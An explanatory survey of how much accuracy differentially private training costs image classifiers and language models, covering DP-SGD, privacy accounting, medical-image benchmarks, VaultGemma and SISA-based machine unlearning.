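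Private training adds separate noise to the gradient for each weight, so the total noise grows with the size of the network. With a million weights, and with the clipping limit C and the noise multiplier σ both set to 1, the noise has a length of about 1,000, while one image contributes a gradient of length at most 1. Many researchers therefore concluded that large networks were unsuitable for private training.

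Large batches help because the sum of the gradients grows with the number of images but the noise does not. With 2,000 copies of each toy image, the clipped sum would be (0, 1,600) and the noise on each weight would still be about 1. In practice, σ has to rise somewhat because larger batches use each image more often. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 required raising σ from 0.88 to 2.49, but the signal-to-noise ratio still rose from 0.06 to 1.75. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, the ratio reached only 0.20, so harder tasks can need even larger batches.

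All this takes computation. In Gaponov and colleagues' experiments, the best batch size was 10 to 100 times larger with privacy than without. Calculating separate gradients is also slow. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) reports that one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training.

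### Counting the privacy spent

A program called a privacy accountant works out ε from the batch size, the noise and the number of steps. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found a simple approximation that holds when σ is above about 2:

ε ≈ η² + 2η√(ln(1/δ)), with η² = q²S/(2σ²),

where S is the number of steps. Their best ImageNet model took 18,000 steps with σ = 2.5 and batches of 32,768 images out of about 1.28 million, so q was about 0.026 and η about 0.97. With δ at 8 in 10 million, the formula gives an ε of 8.2, and their full calculation gave 8.

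The formula also shows why privacy is easier to achieve with more data. Doubling the number of training images while keeping the batch size the same halves q and η, which roughly halves ε. Sander and colleagues found that accuracy also rose.

The choice of accountant can greatly change the ε calculated for the same model. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, with 10,000 steps, σ = 4 and 1% of the data in each batch, ε was at most 9.34 under the best earlier theorem and at most 1.26 under their new method. For the hospital attacker who starts out 50% sure, that lowers the maximum confidence from 99.99% to 78%. Part of any apparent progress at a fixed ε may therefore come from better accounting, since a tighter calculation lets developers add less noise.

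The stated ε can also apply to a different procedure from the one that ran. The proof by Abadi and colleagues assumes that the software picks each image independently at every step, so an attacker cannot know which steps used a given image. Their software instead shuffled the images and split them into batches, which is faster but guarantees that every image appears once per pass, so the proof does not establish the stated ε for the training they ran.

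The meaning of ε also depends on how a proof compares datasets and whether the budget includes tuning. Some proofs compare two datasets that differ by one added record, while others compare two that differ by one replaced record. Gaponov and colleagues note that a budget of ε under the first definition guarantees only 2ε under the second, with a larger δ. Developers also use the private data for tuning, when they train many trial models on it and keep the best settings. De and colleagues say that their budgets don't include this use.

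### CIFAR-10 without public data

The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with no other real images.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2021 | 60.3 | 67.2 | – | – |
| Klause and colleagues, 2022 (ε = 7.5) | – | – | – | 71.7 |
| De and colleagues, 2022 | 56.4 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| Klause and colleagues, revised 2022 | – | – | – | 82.5 |

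Tramèr and Boneh used a ScatterNet, which extracts features with fixed, hand-designed filters and so leaves much less to learn during private training. The model reached 69.3% accuracy at ε = 3, within 2 points of the 71% it reaches without privacy. The gap was small only because accuracy without privacy was also low.

De and colleagues returned to a standard 40-layer network. At ε = 8, their initial version scored 50.8% on images set aside for tuning. Such networks normally use batch normalisation, which mixes information between images and so breaks the privacy proof. Group normalisation, which works within each image, raised accuracy to 66.3%. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised it to 70.0%, and standardising the network's weights brought it to 71.2%.

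The next improvement was larger. Ordinary training often crops or flips images at random, but the usual way of doing this made private training worse. De and colleagues made 16 altered copies of each image and averaged their gradients before clipping. The average still counts as one image's contribution, so the copies use no extra privacy budget. Accuracy rose to 78.4%, and averaging the weights over the course of training raised it to 79.7%. Larger batches and more copies then gave 81.4% on the test images.

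The same design exceeds 95% accuracy with ordinary training, so private training loses about 14 points at ε = 8 and 39 points at ε = 1. A larger network helps only when the privacy budget is large. At ε = 8, the 40-layer network reached 81.4%, compared with 79.5% for a 16-layer one, but at ε = 1 it was slightly less accurate, at 56.4% compared with 56.8%.

At strict privacy budgets, the most useful later idea was to pretrain on artificial images that are generated by random processes and so contain nobody's data. Bao and Bindschaedler's survey reports that Tang and colleagues reached 72.3% accuracy at ε = 1 with this method, about 16 points above De's network.

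Newer training algorithms have not produced a comparable gain. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) uses only the largest 1% or so of the numbers in the noisy gradient at each step. It stores the rest and adds them to the next gradient, so that weak signals build up while noise tends to cancel. It reached 71.4% at ε = 8, compared with 71.0% for DP-SGD in the same experiment, but De's team had already reached 79.5% using DP-SGD and the same network design. Shanmugam and colleagues adjust the noisy gradient to bring out its main directions. Their best score at ε = 4 was 50.3%, far below De's 73.5%. Both methods improved on the DP-SGD results they were tested against, but those results were much weaker than the best from 2022.

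### Protecting the image but not the label

A result from July 2026 looks like a breakthrough. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 88.61% at ε = 8, compared with 92.35% without privacy. The accuracy at ε = 1 is 27 percentage points higher than that of De's network.

The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers only the images and treats their labels as public. It would not suit a hospital that needs to keep diagnoses secret, though it might suit one whose X-rays are private but whose diagnoses are already in a public register. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DP-SGD gives strictly stronger protection.

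Their proof also appears to have a gap. The method adds noise to the probabilities that the network assigns to each label, then calculates the gradient from them. Rao and colleagues argue that this calculation cannot weaken the guarantee because it uses only the noisy probabilities and the public labels, but the gradient also depends on the image. In a network with one layer, the gradient for each label's weights is the image's pixel values multiplied by a single number. The noise changes that number, but the gradient is still a scaled copy of the image. Unless another part of the proof deals with this, the stated ε does not hold even for the images.

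### ImageNet without public data

Private training on ImageNet is harder, with a thousand categories to learn. The record before De's paper was about 7%, at a looser budget of 13.2. These are the main results at ε = 8:

| | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| De and colleagues, 2022 | 32.4 |
| Sander and colleagues, 2022 | 39.2 |
| DiSK, 2024 | 36.9 |
| DP-MicroAdam, 2025 | 38.1 |

Sander and colleagues improved accuracy mostly by finding a way to tune with less compute. Repeating De's experiment takes four days on 32 A100 chips, compared with a few hours for ordinary training on the same hardware, so few teams can try many settings. Sander's team found that accuracy with small batches predicts accuracy with large ones, as long as σ shrinks in proportion to the batch. They searched for good settings with batches of 128, which give almost no privacy but need only one chip for less than a day. They then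 trained once with large batches and the full guarantee. Better training settings added about 6 points to their own rerun of De's method, and a better choice of batch size and number of steps added 3.

*DiSK* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the noise with a Kalman filter, which combines each noisy measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. This raised accuracy from 33.6% to 36.9%. *DiSK* describes its results as surpassing the state of the art, though Sander's figure was higher. DP-MicroAdam came within about a percentage point of Sander's result using a smaller network and Adam's default settings, and trained for 8.5 days on eight H100 chips.

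Private training explains only part of the 51-point gap between Sander's result and the best ordinary models. Sander's network was a variant of ResNet-50, a 2015 design, and De's paper indicates that its accuracy with ordinary training is below 83.8%. Private training therefore lowers this network's accuracy by less than 45 points.

### Do the improvements hold up?

Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 private training techniques whose inventors had claimed record results. All 11 worked as reported in their original settings, but only seven fully delivered the improvement when the dataset or network design changed. The other four tended to come from papers that had tested few tasks, reported a single run, or not checked which part of the method produced the gain.

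In private training, one lucky run is especially likely to be mistaken for a record, because the added noise makes accuracy vary more between runs and slow training discourages repeats. When Sander reran De's ImageNet experiment, for example, accuracy was 30.2%, about two points below the published figure. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend running a new method and its baseline several times and applying a paired statistical test.

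### Does public pretraining count as progress?

Accuracy is far higher when developers first train a network on public images without privacy, then use DP-SGD only to adapt it to the private images. Abadi and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in 2016. With pretraining on ImageNet, De and colleagues reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8. For ImageNet, they pretrained on four billion labelled images belonging to Google and reached 86.7% at ε = 8. The same network scored 88.5% when adapted without privacy, so privacy lowered accuracy by less than 2 points at ε = 8 and by less than 5 at ε = 0.5.

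The penalty also falls as the pretrained model grows. Hudişteanu and colleagues adapted three sizes of an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy at ε = 8, then without privacy.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 92.5 / 97.2 | 71.7 / 84.9 |
| Small | 96.2 / 98.1 | 78.8 / 88.2 |
| Base | 97.1 / 98.5 | 83.6 / 90.5 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the penalty shrank from 4.7 points to 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 13.2 to 6.9 on CIFAR-100.

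Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini dispute what such results show. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025), which Tramèr and Kamath co-wrote, summarises their argument. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist mainly of photographs of everyday things, so a network trained on one has already learned much of what it needs for the other, leaving little to learn in private training. Medical scans look quite different and are rare in public collections, so the same method might work much less well where privacy matters most. Researchers also pretrain on very different collections, which makes it hard to tell whether a better score comes from a better private method or from more public data.

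The argument for pretraining on public data is that people would use private training this way in practice. A hospital with a few thousand scans would have little reason to start from random weights when it could download a capable model. Mokhtari and colleagues accept this as a common use and include it in their proposed tests, but they add that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out large, uncurated datasets. The privacy guarantee also doesn't cover anyone whose picture is in the public data.

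Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Public pretraining clearly makes private models more accurate, which matters to a hospital that plans to use one. But results from models trained from scratch suggest that DP-SGD itself has become little better at learning from private data since 2022.

### Medical images

Mokhtari and colleagues tested the objection on two medical collections. EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of retinas, graded from 0 to 4 for damage caused by diabetes. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. The X-rays come from 64,540 patients, an average of about 3.5 each. The privacy guarantee covers single images, so a budget of 8 per image becomes 24 for a patient with three images.

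Their scores for these collections are AUC (area under the curve), not accuracy. For a single condition, AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The paper contrasts 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AUCs of 78.52% on CheXpert and 71.00% on EyePACS, but the two measures are not comparable, because random guessing gives an AUC of 50% but an accuracy of only 10% on CIFAR-10's ten categories. The paper's table gives slightly different AUCs, 78.46% and 69.34%. The paper also reports that CLIP, a large public model, classifies CIFAR-10 with 99.75% "accuracy" before it is trained on any CIFAR-10 images. That figure is probably an AUC too, because similar entries in the tables have an accuracy of about 94.5% in brackets beside them.

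Without any medical training, CLIP's AUC was 59.1% on CheXpert and 50.7% on EyePACS, a set of retinal images. Guessing would score 50%. So although CLIP needs almost no private data to classify CIFAR-10, it has nearly everything to learn about classifying retinal images.

Mokhtari and colleagues also tried De's five improvements in order, dropping any that did not help before trying the next. These are the results at ε = 3 for a ScatterNet followed by a small trainable network:

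| | EyePACS, AUC | CheXpert, AUC | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 57.1 | 79.2 | 55.2 |
| Best normalisation | 66.4 | 81.0 | 68.3 |
| Larger batches | 66.2 | 81.5 | 66.5 |
| Weight standardisation | 65.8 | 82.1 | 69.0 |
| Several copies per image | 65.7 | 81.4 | 69.2 |
| Weight averaging | 66.7 | 82.2 | 68.1 |

Normalisation helped everywhere. The other four techniques added 13 points for De's network on CIFAR-10, but 0.3 on EyePACS and 1.2 on CheXpert. Larger batches may have failed to help on EyePACS because the dataset is small. The number of passes through the data was fixed, so larger batches meant fewer training steps.

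Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images. But the choice of network may explain part of this result, and may matter as much as the type of image, because in their table the four techniques added less than a point with this network even on CIFAR-10. Their tests with CLIP features are better evidence, because making several copies of each image helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but usually made no difference or did harm on EyePACS.

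The next table gives AUC in per cent with and without privacy. The Wide-ResNet is the same kind of network that De used.

| | EyePACS, ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy | CheXpert, ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet and small network | 63.7 | 67.4 | 69.3 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Wide-ResNet from scratch | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
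| CLIP features and small network | 65.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Best published elsewhere | – | – | 95.1 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 93.7 |

At ε = 8, pretraining on ImageNet's everyday photographs raised the private Wide-ResNet's AUC on EyePACS, a set of retinal images, by 23 points. The non-private version gained almost as much, so the gap between them narrowed only from 4.3 points to 2.8. On CheXpert, the gap narrowed from 8.6 points to 5.0.

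The CLIP row shows how a small penalty can mislead. On CheXpert, privacy at ε = 8 barely lowered that model's AUC, but its AUC was 11 points below the best ordinary model's. The table may also understate the penalties, because the ordinary versions do not seem to have been tuned in the same way. With De's improvements, the private ScatterNet reached 82.2% on CheXpert at ε = 3, above the 80.7% listed for its ordinary version.

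The best private models trail the best ordinary models by much more on EyePACS than on CheXpert. On CheXpert, the best private result, which used a larger public collection for pretraining, trails by 4.5 points at ε = 8 and 7.4 at ε = 1. On EyePACS, which has less than a sixth as many training images, the best private model in the table trails by 14 points at ε = 8 and 26 at ε = 1.

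## How far behind are privately trained language models?

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict words in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns a particular task from a much smaller collection. Developers can use DP-SGD in both stages or only in fine-tuning. The record is a passage of text instead of an image. The accuracy penalty is small in many results where only fine-tuning is private, but large when both stages are private.

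### What each guarantee covers

Suppose a hospital downloads a public model and privately fine-tunes it on patients' letters. The privacy guarantee covers the letters but not the web pages from pretraining. If the model has memorised a phone number from one of those pages, private fine-tuning does not erase it. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

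Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) argue in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* that because the pretrained models are already public, fine-tuning one privately adds little to whatever harm their release has done. That argument works for the hospital, but not for a company about to pretrain a new model on personal data.

The record that the guarantee covers also differs between fine-tuning methods. It may be a sentence and its label, or a maths problem and its answer. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) trains models on people's choices between pairs of answers and reports results comparable to those of ordinary training, but its guarantee covers only the choices.

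### Larger models lost less in fine-tuning

In October 2021, two groups found that larger language models lose less accuracy than smaller ones when trained privately. Researchers had expected larger models to lose the most, because DP-SGD adds more noise in total to larger networks. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes at an ε of about 6.7 and tested them on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and DART, which asks the model to turn table entries into sentences. BLEU measures how closely those sentences match human-written ones.

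| | Private | Ordinary | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base, MNLI accuracy, % | 83.5 | 87.6 | 4.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large, MNLI accuracy, % | 87.8 | 90.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium, DART, BLEU | 42.0 | 47.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, DART, BLEU | 43.1 | 47.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, DART, BLEU | 43.8 | 48.1 | 4.3 |

On MNLI, the error ratio also fell, from 1.33 to 1.24, so the larger model was closer to its ordinary version by both measures. On DART, most of the improvement came between the first two sizes. Yu and colleagues note that as models grow even larger, the extra noise might eventually outweigh the benefit of size.

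The groups disagreed about why fine-tuning worked so well. Yu and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and trained a small set of new ones, less than 1% of the total in their RoBERTa-Large tests, which keeps noise out of most of the model. But Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, trained every weight and did about as well. They traced earlier poor results from training every weight partly to a software bug. They also showed that the small batches and low learning rates typical of ordinary fine-tuning hurt private training.

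Pretraining made a much bigger difference. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write restaurant descriptions at ε = 8. The pretrained model scored 63.2 BLEU, compared with 69.5 when fine-tuned without privacy. A model trained from scratch on the same private examples scored 24.2. The pretrained model could already write English, so it only had to learn the format and style of the descriptions from the private data.

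### Fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Later studies often start from a model that can already do the task reasonably well. The size of the penalty then depends on how much there was left to learn, so it helps to calculate the share of the improvement that private training keeps:

share kept = (private score − starting score) / (ordinary score − starting score).

In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues fine-tuned a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters on the internal code of their employer, JetBrains. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and training favours the correct ones.

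| | ε | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Code, overlap with the correct text | 30 | 92% |
| Code, matching lines | 30 | 73% |
| Code, quality as rated by a language model | 30 | 70% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 8 | 90% |
| MATH, competition maths | 8 | 85% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 8 | 45% |

The code results come with a very weak guarantee. At ε = 30, one training example can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 10 trillion. Grigorenko and colleagues rely instead on a test in which an attacker tries to tell training examples from other code. The attacker's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.61 (guessing gives 0.5), which is useful evidence but not a proof.

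Zhao and colleagues provide what they believe is the first differential privacy guarantee for this kind of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes eight answers, and training compares each answer's reward with the group average. Zhao and colleagues combine the eight answers' gradients and clip the result once, so the problem and its answers count as a single record. Clipping each gradient separately would let one problem contribute eight clipped gradients, and training would then need eight times as much noise.

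The high shares on the maths tests are less impressive than they look because there was little improvement to keep. On MATH, private training with rewards scored 2.65 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical run without rewards. The advantage fell to 1.3 points when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, so about half of it came from learning to format answers. On CommonsenseQA, where the model had more to learn, a non-private run with the same settings scored 5.8 points higher than the private one.

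Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) are also less optimistic, writing in *DP-SelFT* that the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning "remains substantial". Their method chooses which layers to train by testing candidates on private synthetic text. At ε = 5, it raised a 350-million-parameter model's average accuracy on four language tasks from 65.0% to 67.3%. In 2021, Yu and colleagues had averaged 90.3% on four similar tasks with RoBERTa-Large, at a slightly looser privacy budget. The choice of pretrained model can evidently matter far more than a new private training method.

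None of these newer studies repeats the 2021 comparison across a range of much larger models, so the evidence that the penalty shrinks with size comes mainly from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### Private BERT

Private pretraining is harder because the model starts with no knowledge of language. In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021), Anil, Ghazi and colleagues trained BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter model that learns by filling in hidden words. Their guarantee covered each of the 346 million sentence pairs in the training data. At ε = 5.36, the private model filled in 60.5% of the hidden tokens correctly, compared with about 70% for ordinary BERT.

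Increasing the batch size improved accuracy more than loosening the privacy budget (ε) did. The best private run with 32,768 examples per batch reached 38.5% accuracy, and increasing the batch to about 2 million examples raised that by 22 points at the same ε. With batches of 65,536, raising ε from 1.08 to 10.6 increased accuracy from 33.2% to 42.9%.

These batches made training take much more computation. Ordinary BERT reached 70% accuracy after 14,063 steps with the smaller batches, or about 460 million examples. The private model trained for 20,000 steps with the largest batches, or about 42 billion examples. It processed about 90 times as many examples and was still about 10 points less accurate.

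Anil and colleagues also found that the noise unexpectedly kept enlarging the weights in some layers of BERT. In these layers, multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the output, but larger weights make the gradients smaller, so the learning signal gradually weakened. The researchers fixed this by shrinking the weights much more strongly at each step than ordinary training does.

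A later private model, T5, lost little accuracy in pretraining, according to the survey *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023). But private models still had at most hundreds of millions of parameters, while ordinary ones had grown far larger.

### Why the best private model is small

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation among model size, batch size and training steps. It measures performance by the loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct token.

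Their central quantity is the noise-to-batch ratio, σ/B. With a clipping limit of 1, this is the standard deviation of the noise that remains after dividing by the batch size B. They modelled the loss as

loss = L(M, T, σ/B),

where M is the number of parameters and T is the number of steps. The privacy budget and the amount of data affect the loss only through σ/B. Given ε, the number of people N who each contribute one passage, the batch size and the number of steps, a privacy accountant calculates the smallest σ that the proof allows.

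To estimate L, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and without noise. For each size and noise level, they fitted the curve E + A/T^α to predict the loss after longer training. They then interpolated between the results.

The computation in a training run is approximately

6 · M · B · S · T,

where S is the number of tokens in each passage. If the total is fixed, doubling the size of the model halves the number of passages it can process. An ordinary developer loses some training data this way. A private developer also has to use smaller batches, which usually raises σ/B, or take fewer steps.

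Larger models are also more vulnerable to a given amount of noise. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the ratio of noise to signal in a layer grows with the square root of its width. If every layer becomes four times as wide, the batch size has to double to keep the same ratio at a given σ.

With the same amount of computation, the best size for a private model is much smaller than for an ordinary one. McKenna and colleagues estimate that with 10^22 operations, the best size is roughly 10^8 parameters with privacy and 10^10 without.

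### A worked example

If 100 million people each contribute a passage of 512 tokens and ε is 1, McKenna and colleagues recommend training a model with 130 million parameters for 58,000 steps, with 220,000 passages per batch.

1. The model processes 220,000 × 512 × 58,000 tokens, or about 6.5 trillion. It sees each passage about 128 times.
2. Training takes 6 × 130 million × 6.5 trillion operations, or about 5.1 × 10^21. The paper gives 5.2 × 10^21, and rounding explains the difference.
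3. The approximation for ε that Sander and colleagues derived for image classifiers gives a σ of about 3.3. Dividing by the batch size gives a noise-to-batch ratio of about 0.000015.
4. Across 130 million parameters, noise of this size has a total length of about 0.17. The average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1, and usually much less, because different passages pull the weights in different directions.
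5. The predicted loss is 2.26. This is the loss of a model that has narrowed each missing token down to between nine and ten equally likely candidates.

Developers of non-private models often use about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, the same computation would train a model with 6.6 billion parameters, about 50 times as many, on only a fiftieth as many passages. At the same noise-to-batch ratio, the noise in that larger model would have a length of about 1.2, longer than the average gradient can be.

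Extra computation eventually stops helping. The next table gives the predicted loss at the point where McKenna and colleagues judge that this happens:

| People contributing | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

At ε = 1, going from 10 million people to 100 million lowers the loss from 3.73 to 2.26. Loosening the budget to ε = 4 with 10 million people lowers it only to 2.81. A company with a very large collection of text can therefore offer a strict guarantee while losing much less accuracy than a hospital would. The small differences in the bottom row may be partly due to the limited size of the models.

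The exact saturation point is uncertain. For the worked example, the paper's main text puts it at around 10^20 operations, about a fiftieth of the figure in its table. The predictions for large batches also come from experiments with batches of only 1,024. McKenna and colleagues found that smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at the same noise-to-batch ratio, and could not explain why.

### VaultGemma

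In September 2025, Google used a refined version of these laws to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. Its final loss was within 1% of the prediction. Google described VaultGemma as the largest and best open language model with fully private pretraining.

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as its Gemma 2 models. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data. The noise multiplier σ was 0.614, so the noise-to-batch ratio was about 0.0000012, a twelfth of the ratio in the worked example. This little noise was enough because the data contains about 13 billion sequences, so each had only a tiny chance of being in any given batch.

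The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence. If we ignore δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a particular sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure. This limit applies to individual sequences rather than to documents or people. The software split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the proof treats each copy as a separate record. If a one-sequence document was sampled seven times, the attacker's odds could grow by a factor of up to e^14, about 1.2 million, instead of e^2, about 7.

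The table compares VaultGemma with two ordinary models, Google's Gemma 3 1B and OpenAI's GPT-2. All scores are in per cent.

| | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, hard science questions | 25 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| ARC-Easy, easier science questions | 25 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 25 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
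| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 50 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| SocialIQA, social situations | 33 | 46.2 | – | 49.3 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 50 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 by an average of 14 points. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall a fact instead of choosing from a list. Some of the small gaps are misleading. On BoolQ, for example, the answer to about 62% of the questions is "yes", so a program that always said "yes" would score as well as VaultGemma.

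Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Google's later improvements to its ordinary models rather than from privacy, because VaultGemma uses the data and most of the design of Gemma 2. In another way, the comparison understates the effect of privacy. VaultGemma's training took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. By the 20-token rule, that is enough to train an ordinary model with around 50 billion parameters, which would be far stronger than Gemma 3 1B.

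### Is the lag five years?

Google based the lag of roughly five years in its *VaultGemma* announcement on a comparison with GPT-2. OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in November 2019, and Google released VaultGemma five years and ten months later, on 12 September 2025, so "nearly six years" would be more accurate.

The lag also varies between tests. On HellaSwag and PIQA, GPT-2 scores higher than VaultGemma, so ordinary models had passed VaultGemma's scores by November 2019. The lag on those tests is at least five years and ten months. On TriviaQA, VaultGemma scores almost twice as high as GPT-2, so the lag there may be shorter.

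Across the six tests with scores for both models, GPT-2 is 3.1 points ahead of Google's privately trained model on average. Much of that lead comes from ARC-Challenge, where GPT-2's score looks suspicious because it beats Gemma 3 on these hard questions but trails it by 20 points on the easy ones. Without that test, GPT-2's lead shrinks to 1 point, which supports Google's description of its private model and GPT-2 as similar.

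The comparison with GPT-2 measures the lag at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether private models are catching up. If a private model released in September 2027 only matches ordinary models from November 2021, the lag will still be five years and ten months, but if it matches models from November 2023, the lag will have fallen by two years.

Private BERT gives an earlier estimate of the lag. Google published ordinary BERT in October 2018, and the private version came out in August 2021 with a lower score, so its lag was at least two years and ten months. These figures don't establish that the lag has doubled since then, because the BERT figure is only a minimum, the two models were evaluated on different tests, and VaultGemma has a much stricter privacy budget.

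### Since VaultGemma

No larger or better privately pretrained language model appears to have come out by December 2026. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a way to find a good learning rate on a small private model and reuse it on a wider one. This could reduce the compute needed to plan large private training runs, but the paper's language experiments used GPT-2.

Ordinary models kept advancing over the same months. By June 2026, Google's Gemma line had reached its fourth generation, and *PACUTE* (2026) tested versions with up to 31 billion parameters on Filipino. As long as VaultGemma remains the best private model, its lag will keep growing. Measured from GPT-2's release, the lag had reached about seven years by December 2026. The growing lag may reflect a lack of investment more than a limit of private training, because nobody seems to have published a larger attempt.

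## What does it cost to prove that data has been removed from a model?

Retraining from scratch without the deleted record gives an exact guarantee of removal, and it reduces accuracy only because there is slightly less training data. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) removed 1,000 images from each of three training sets and retrained. Test accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.2% on handwritten digits and from 83.0% to 82.4% on CIFAR-10. It stayed at 93.3% on SVHN, a set of street-level photos of house numbers.

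A developer can avoid a full training run for every deletion request by collecting requests and retraining once for all of them, but the data then stays in the model until that retraining. Faster methods usually lose some accuracy or give a weaker guarantee, so a result means little without its accuracy, its computation compared with retraining, and the ε and δ of its guarantee.

### Retraining only part of the model

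*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting each record's influence to one part of the system. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their votes to produce each answer. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model whose shard held it.

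Suppose a shop splits 100,000 customer records into ten shards of 10,000 and trains a separate model on each. When a customer asks for deletion, the shop retrains one model on the other 9,999 records in that shard, which takes about a tenth of the original computation. Dividing each shard into slices reduces this a little further. With ten slices of 1,000 records, the model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the software saves a copy before adding each slice. If the deleted record was in the eighth slice, retraining resumes from the copy saved just before that slice was added. If every stage makes the same number of passes through its data, an average deletion repeats 70% of the shard's training, which reduces the retraining from 10% of the original computation to 7%. With more slices, this figure approaches 6.7%.

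Sharding saves less when many requests arrive together. Ten random requests affect 6.5 of the ten shards on average, and thirty affect 9.6. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

They tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| | Requests | Speed-up over retraining | Accuracy lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|
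| Purchase, shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 |
| SVHN | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 (top five guesses) |

The speed-ups differ mainly because the number of requests differs. Eight random requests affect about 7 of the 20 shards, 18 affect about 12, and 39 affect about 17. With four requests, on a smaller version of ImageNet, the speed-up was 8.01 times.

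The accuracy losses depend on the task. Each ImageNet model was trained on a twentieth of the photographs, or about 64 per category. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the loss on complex tasks to about 2 points, but the guarantee then does not cover the pretraining data.

SISA guarantees that deleting a record leaves a model exactly equivalent to one from SISA training that never used it. SISA training produces a less accurate model than ordinary training of a single model, and every user gets the less accurate model from the first day, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. The developer also has to store up to 1,000 copies of the model.

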